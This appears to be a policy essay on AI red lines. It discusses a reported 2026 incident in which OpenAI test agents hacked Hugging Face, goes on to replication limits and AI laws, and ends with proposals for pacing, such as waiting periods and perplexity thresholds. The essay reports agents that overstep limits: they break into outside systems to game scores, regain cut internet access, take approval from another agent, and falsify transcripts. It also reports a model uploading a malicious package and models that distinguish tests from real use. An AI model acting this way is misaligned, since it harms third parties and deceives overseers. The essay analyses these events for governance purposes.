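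Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had misunderstood it, and could have cheated successfully days earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. In early July, after an outage, security staff closed some of the holes and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the problem didn't realize that agents had been communicating. The fix that seemed to have worked and the information that never reached the people who needed it both resemble what Vaughan described. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act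 on several warning signs.

Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on a real company's servers, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". Anyone setting a limit that depends on human approval has to account for agents that accept approval from each other.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had also entered real systems. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real.

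### Was any of it replication?

Neither OpenAI's account nor Anthropic's describes a model copying its weights to an outside computer, so none of these incidents was replication in the usual sense. But the OpenAI agents did carry out parts of it by gaining control of outside computers, using one as a base for further attacks, and regaining internet access after OpenAI had cut it off.

They also had less need to copy themselves. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, many running the same model. According to METR, one agent passed its unfinished work to another with the same task, and the second agent then directed hundreds of others. This gave the group some of the benefits of replication, such as extra labour and a project that could outlast the agent that started it, without moving any weights.

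METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a broader idea that fits such cases better. A "rogue deployment" is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, inside or outside a company. METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It expected that to change within months. The July agents don't quite fit this definition either, because OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, but not what they were doing.

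### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and changed a good deal.

| Area | What changed | What did not change, or remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Stricter separation of test computers from the internet and from each other; tighter control of access to weights | OpenAI still tests dangerous abilities, and some paused work has resumed |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of the reasoning of all tool-using agents in training and tests, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI runs the checks itself |
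| Stopping | Staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | No outsider can order a pause under these rules |
| Training | A two-week pause in some training; the largest planned run on hold in late August | OpenAI released Astra by 4 September |
| Investigation | Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied over a thousand transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable | OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information |
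| Safety policy | OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework | The announced measures include no separate threshold for replication |

These measures were expensive, and the monitoring rule directly addresses what went wrong. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the changes were not simply a reaction to the attack. OpenAI was also preparing for Astra, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to the attack alone.

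Politicians reacted within days. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of such incidents, The National (2026) reported. Two other members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the attack, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California later sued OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log every such incident and open the worst to independent investigation.

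So far the incidents seem to have strengthened the expectation that developers must contain their agents. No company defended the break-ins as acceptable, and OpenAI's disclosure apparently prompted Anthropic to look for its own cases. The incidents have done little to strengthen the limit on replication, because no agent replicated itself and the debate was about hacking.

There is also a risk that people will get used to these incidents. METR had already documented dozens of smaller ones across the major companies, and by September a break-in during a test was no longer unheard of. Each company could correctly explain its own case by a faulty setup or an impossible task, just as NASA had true explanations for its burned O-rings. Normalization would be easier to see if companies began to report such break-ins as an ordinary part of testing, or relaxed monitoring because it slowed research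 and nothing had happened for a while.

### A ban on the ability, a ban on the act, or a duty to prevent it

How well a limit on replication meets the conditions for a lasting prohibition depends on how people write it.

| Condition | No system may be able to replicate | No system may replicate without permission | Developers must prevent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | No; it depends on the target and the test | Fairly clear, if permission is specific | Clear only if the rule names the measures |
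| Detection | Tests, which can miss abilities | Possible inside a company, hard outside | Inspection, before anything goes wrong |
| Attribution | Easy for a known developer | Hard once copies have spread | Easy |
| Costly response | Could block a release | Cannot punish the system itself | Fines or a halt to training |
| Domestic law | Would need an agreed test | Hacking laws cover part of it | Could work like other safety law |
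| Defenders | Mainly safety researchers | Almost everyone | Security staff, regulators and insurers |
| Benefit of breaking it | High, because the skills are useful | Low for companies, high for criminals | Moderate, because security slows research |

The Beijing scientists proposed to limit the ability to replicate, which is the version of this red line least likely to hold. A model that can set up servers, install software and move large files has most of what it needs to replicate, and customers pay for all of those skills. Tests are also becoming less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Models that anyone can download already have the ability to replicate, at least in the weak sense that Fudan tested.

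A ban on the act of replication has a great advantage because developers gain almost nothing from unauthorized copying. In this respect it resembles the nuclear taboo more than most AI limits do. But the ban must define permission precisely, because cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a service when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. An agent in that position might reasonably take its instructions as permission to copy itself. A usable rule would specify who can approve copies, how many are allowed and on which machines.

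Such a ban also relies on someone noticing violations. Inside a company, the logs should show that a model has copied itself, although METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the July transcripts it evaluated. Outside the company, a copy looks much like any other AI model running on a rented server, and investigators may never learn who started it.

A duty on developers avoids some of these problems, because inspectors can check it before any model escapes and know whom to hold responsible. The most useful measure is probably to keep weights where agents can't read them. Another is to limit how fast data can leave. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it out at one megabyte per second would take 33 hours, giving a monitor time to react. Neither measure is enough alone, because agents with administrator access, like those at OpenAI in July,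 might be able to change the settings.

The duty could still erode. If a law required only "adequate" security, developers would have the same room for interpretation that American lawyers found in "severe" pain. A list of required measures would be harder to reinterpret but would need frequent updates, and each update would be an opportunity to weaken it. On balance, I expect a duty with named measures, backed by a ban on the act, to last longest, with the strictness of the measures based on tests of the ability.

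None of this works once a developer has published the weights. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models' own refusals were inconsistent and that rewording the request could get around them. The duty would have to apply earlier, to the decision to publish, and afterwards to whoever runs the model.

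## Attempts by governments and companies to fix the limits in place

Governments have begun to use laws to restrict how AI developers set and change their own limits, and in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. How well such measures resist erosion depends on what they fix in place, who checks compliance, and what a developer loses by breaking them.

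### What the laws forbid

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Companies cannot revise this list, but it does not cover replication, self-improvement or help with weapons. Frontier developers earn little from the banned practices, which is probably one reason lawmakers could agree to ban them.

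The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories must consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code fixes this list, but each developer defines measurable tiers of risk for each danger, decides which tiers to accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable by that standard. The code also asks for at least one tier that the model has not reached, but a developer can comply by adding a higher tier whenever a model reaches the current highest one.

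California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law sets no threshold of its own, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works in much the same way. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. The meaning of "unreasonable" would have been open to dispute, but the prohibition would have imposed a limit that developers had not written themselves.

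| Law | What it fixes | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Eight uses of AI | National authorities | A fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A duty to reduce systemic risk; the developer sets the acceptable level | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover; the Commission can also order a model off the market |
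| SB 53 | A duty to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | A state emergency office receives the reports; the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

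Before the two state laws, a company that broke its own policy risked only its reputation, and it decided for itself what the policy meant. Now California can take the company to court, where a judge would decide. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, SB 53, which OpenAI denied. Without the law, OpenAI's own reading of its framework would have been final.

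A drawback of California's SB 53 is that it punishes broken promises, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Developers in the state therefore have one more reason to write "would strongly consider pausing" instead of "will pause". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law played any part.

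### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can be liable for negligence regardless of what it promised. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards, and argues that the attack was a foreseeable result.

The case could show whether a court can impose a limit that no legislature has written. If the court decides that a careful developer would have kept its agents off the internet, other developers and their insurers will have good reason to treat that as the standard. OpenAI's own account of the incident helps California, because staff had seen agents using the internet without permission weeks earlier. OpenAI could reply that the incident did little harm and that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate. A settlement would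 leave the standard unclear.

The small amount of harm points to a weakness in using liability to hold a red line. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court can award compensation for minor damage, but a company responsible for damage on that larger scale might be unable to pay. A developer that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it has little financial reason to guard against a still larger one.

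Lawmakers could also weaken liability by treating compliance with a safety law as a defence, much as Congress gave American interrogators a defence if they had relied on legal advice. Amodei opposes this, writing that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own.

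### The diplomacy of 2026

On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at its launch, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

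UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address that week, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to license AI companies, bar unsafe ones from their markets and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

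Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), also commits its signatories to making advanced AI "widely available".

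President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but he made two smaller agreements. During President Xi's state visit in September, Trump's government took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his second essay. The hotline doesn't oblige either country to refrain from anything, but it may let each government learn sooner that something has gone wrong, and it could prevent one from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

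On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which is the closest the accord comes to a red line. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

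As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the enforceable agreement that the Global Call for AI Red Lines had urged them to reach by the end of the year. They had made more progress on detecting dangers than on prohibiting anything, though the pledges on testing and incident warnings could help a later agreement work.

### What AI companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. They warn that AI progress may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

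The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta AI, so some people inside the companies could defend a limit. Those who objected to decisions at NASA and in the Pentagon were mostly too junior or too few to stop them, but several of the signatories run the research that a limit would slow. They therefore have more power to uphold a limit, but also more to lose from it.

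The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The group suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. A country could then find out whether its rules work before asking others to adopt them. One objection is that foreign competitors could keep building such AI in the meantime.

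### Outsiders inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei calls this the key step toward making any promise to slow down verifiable. An evaluator who sees only a finished model can't tell, for instance, whether the company used it for research last week.

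Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. These supervisors are public officials who can order a bank to change its conduct, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit chemical plants because a treaty requires it. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic only because the company agreed, and Anthropic could redact the evidence in METR's October assessment.

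Legal authority doesn't guarantee independence either. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who spend months among a company's engineers might similarly adopt their view of what is normal. Rotating the evaluators and paying them from a fund the company doesn't control would help.

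### A fourteen-day wait

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Häggström (2026) quotes his reasoning at length in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei describes a range of activities, from AI models writing code for filtering training data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He calls the latter full recursive self-improvement and thinks no company should attempt it.

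Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei responds that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may extend its own.

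Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, in which case the six 14-day waits would total 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving towards an unseen cliff in fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the only sensible course is to stop the car.

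His calculation is rough, but Amodei's argument supports the conclusion. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, one per generation, would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower end of that range. Anthropic's wait would add less than a quarter of a year.

However, a fixed wait becomes more restrictive relative to the speed of research as AI development accelerates. The table shows how many times longer a generation would take with the wait, assuming that each generation needs the previous one's help and that no useful research happens during the wait.

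| Time per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.08 times | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.47 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 5 days | 3.8 times | 13 times | 19 times |

A 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that takes six months per generation, but under these assumptions it would limit every company to 26 generations a year, however fast its models worked. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

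The promise is also open to interpretation. It covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so someone has to decide whether a tool that speeds up all experiments counts. And because the 14 days begin after training, the wording doesn't clearly cover a nearly finished version of the model. Embedded evaluators could catch the worst abuses, but only if Anthropic first defined the excluded research in writing.

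Anthropic has also taken more expensive steps. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Häggström would reply that a company on course to destroy the world should do whatever it can to change course, whatever its competitors do. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that an authoritarian state might otherwise get there first, so the two disagree much more about the danger itself than about the right number of days.

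### A limit measured by perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That red line is absolute, but they don't propose a way to tell when control is about to be lost.

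They favour measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike ordinary tests, which become useless once models pass them, perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training.

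Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on loss. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

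Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that raise the loss without making the model any weaker. Even honest comparisons are difficult, because scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one uses tokens averaging four characters and the other uses tokens averaging five. If the first has a loss of 1 per token, the second has a loss of 1.25, and their perplexities are 2.7 and 3.5. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, but it would not fix the problem Kaplan describes, in which the model really does predict text less well but remains just as capable.

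Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the danger much more closely, but Anthropic and METR could not agree in August on how to judge the last one. Perplexity can be measured precisely but is a slightly wrong measure of the danger, while the results of Kaplan's measures would be disputed. Companies under pressure could exploit either weakness, so a usable limit probably needs both kinds of measure, with the stricter result deciding.

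| Measure | What it fixes | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Four layers of control, with no limit on capability | Company staff, outside auditors and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | When a new model may help improve later ones | Anthropic, with METR's evaluators inside the company | Bad publicity |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, for 60 to 90 days at first | Embedded evaluators; an agency could lengthen the wait | Whatever penalty the law set |
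| OpenAI's proposed limits | How far AI may exceed people; no first limit yet | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

The last row follows *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic could strengthen the commitment in its row without waiting for Congress by writing the 14-day wait into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then fine the company for breaking that commitment.

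### A new red line or a replacement?

The scientists who met in Beijing proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement in 2024, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research was another. Less than three weeks after Anthropic declared that the raised version of its threshold had been met, Amodei proposed preventing only *full* recursive self-improvement.

Each new version of the limit has permitted more of what AI companies were already doing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and agents delegate hours of work to other agents. A limit that applies only when humans have no involvement or understanding allows all of this. It could also erode, as human control over nuclear weapons might, if a researcher still counts as involved after approving a plan too complicated to understand.

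The waiting period therefore replaces limits that Anthropic has passed or withdrawn, and it is weaker because the company now has to wait rather than stop. But it is better designed in one respect, because it depends on what people do with a model and when, which computer logs can record. The earlier thresholds were based on what a model could do, which nobody could measure well. For someone who wants a limit to last, a modest rule that an outsider can check may be more useful than an ambitious one that depends on a survey of 16 employees.

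### Whether a small first limit grows

Supporters of modest limits hope to tighten them later, while critics fear that these limits will satisfy the public and no one will go further, and both outcomes have happened.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three years later governments agreed to eliminate them, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty had a procedure for tightening its limits in response to regular scientific reviews, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Chemical companies also found substitutes they could sell.

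In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Fallout had been the main cause of public alarm, which faded once testing moved underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

The waiting period Amodei wants written into law has one of the Montreal Protocol's advantages, because an agency could lengthen it without going back to Congress. Amodei also wants federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead barred the states from regulating frontier AI, no state could set a stricter limit than the first federal one. OpenAI intends to loosen its limits as safety methods improve. That would be justified if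 the evidence about safeguards were good, but a company eager to build its next model could easily overrate that evidence.

Anthropic's wait has no such procedure, and no outsider can extend it. It barely slows the company while each generation takes months. If a generation took five days, the same wait could nearly quadruple that time. The limit would do the most good at that speed, but a company acting alone would also be most tempted to drop it then.
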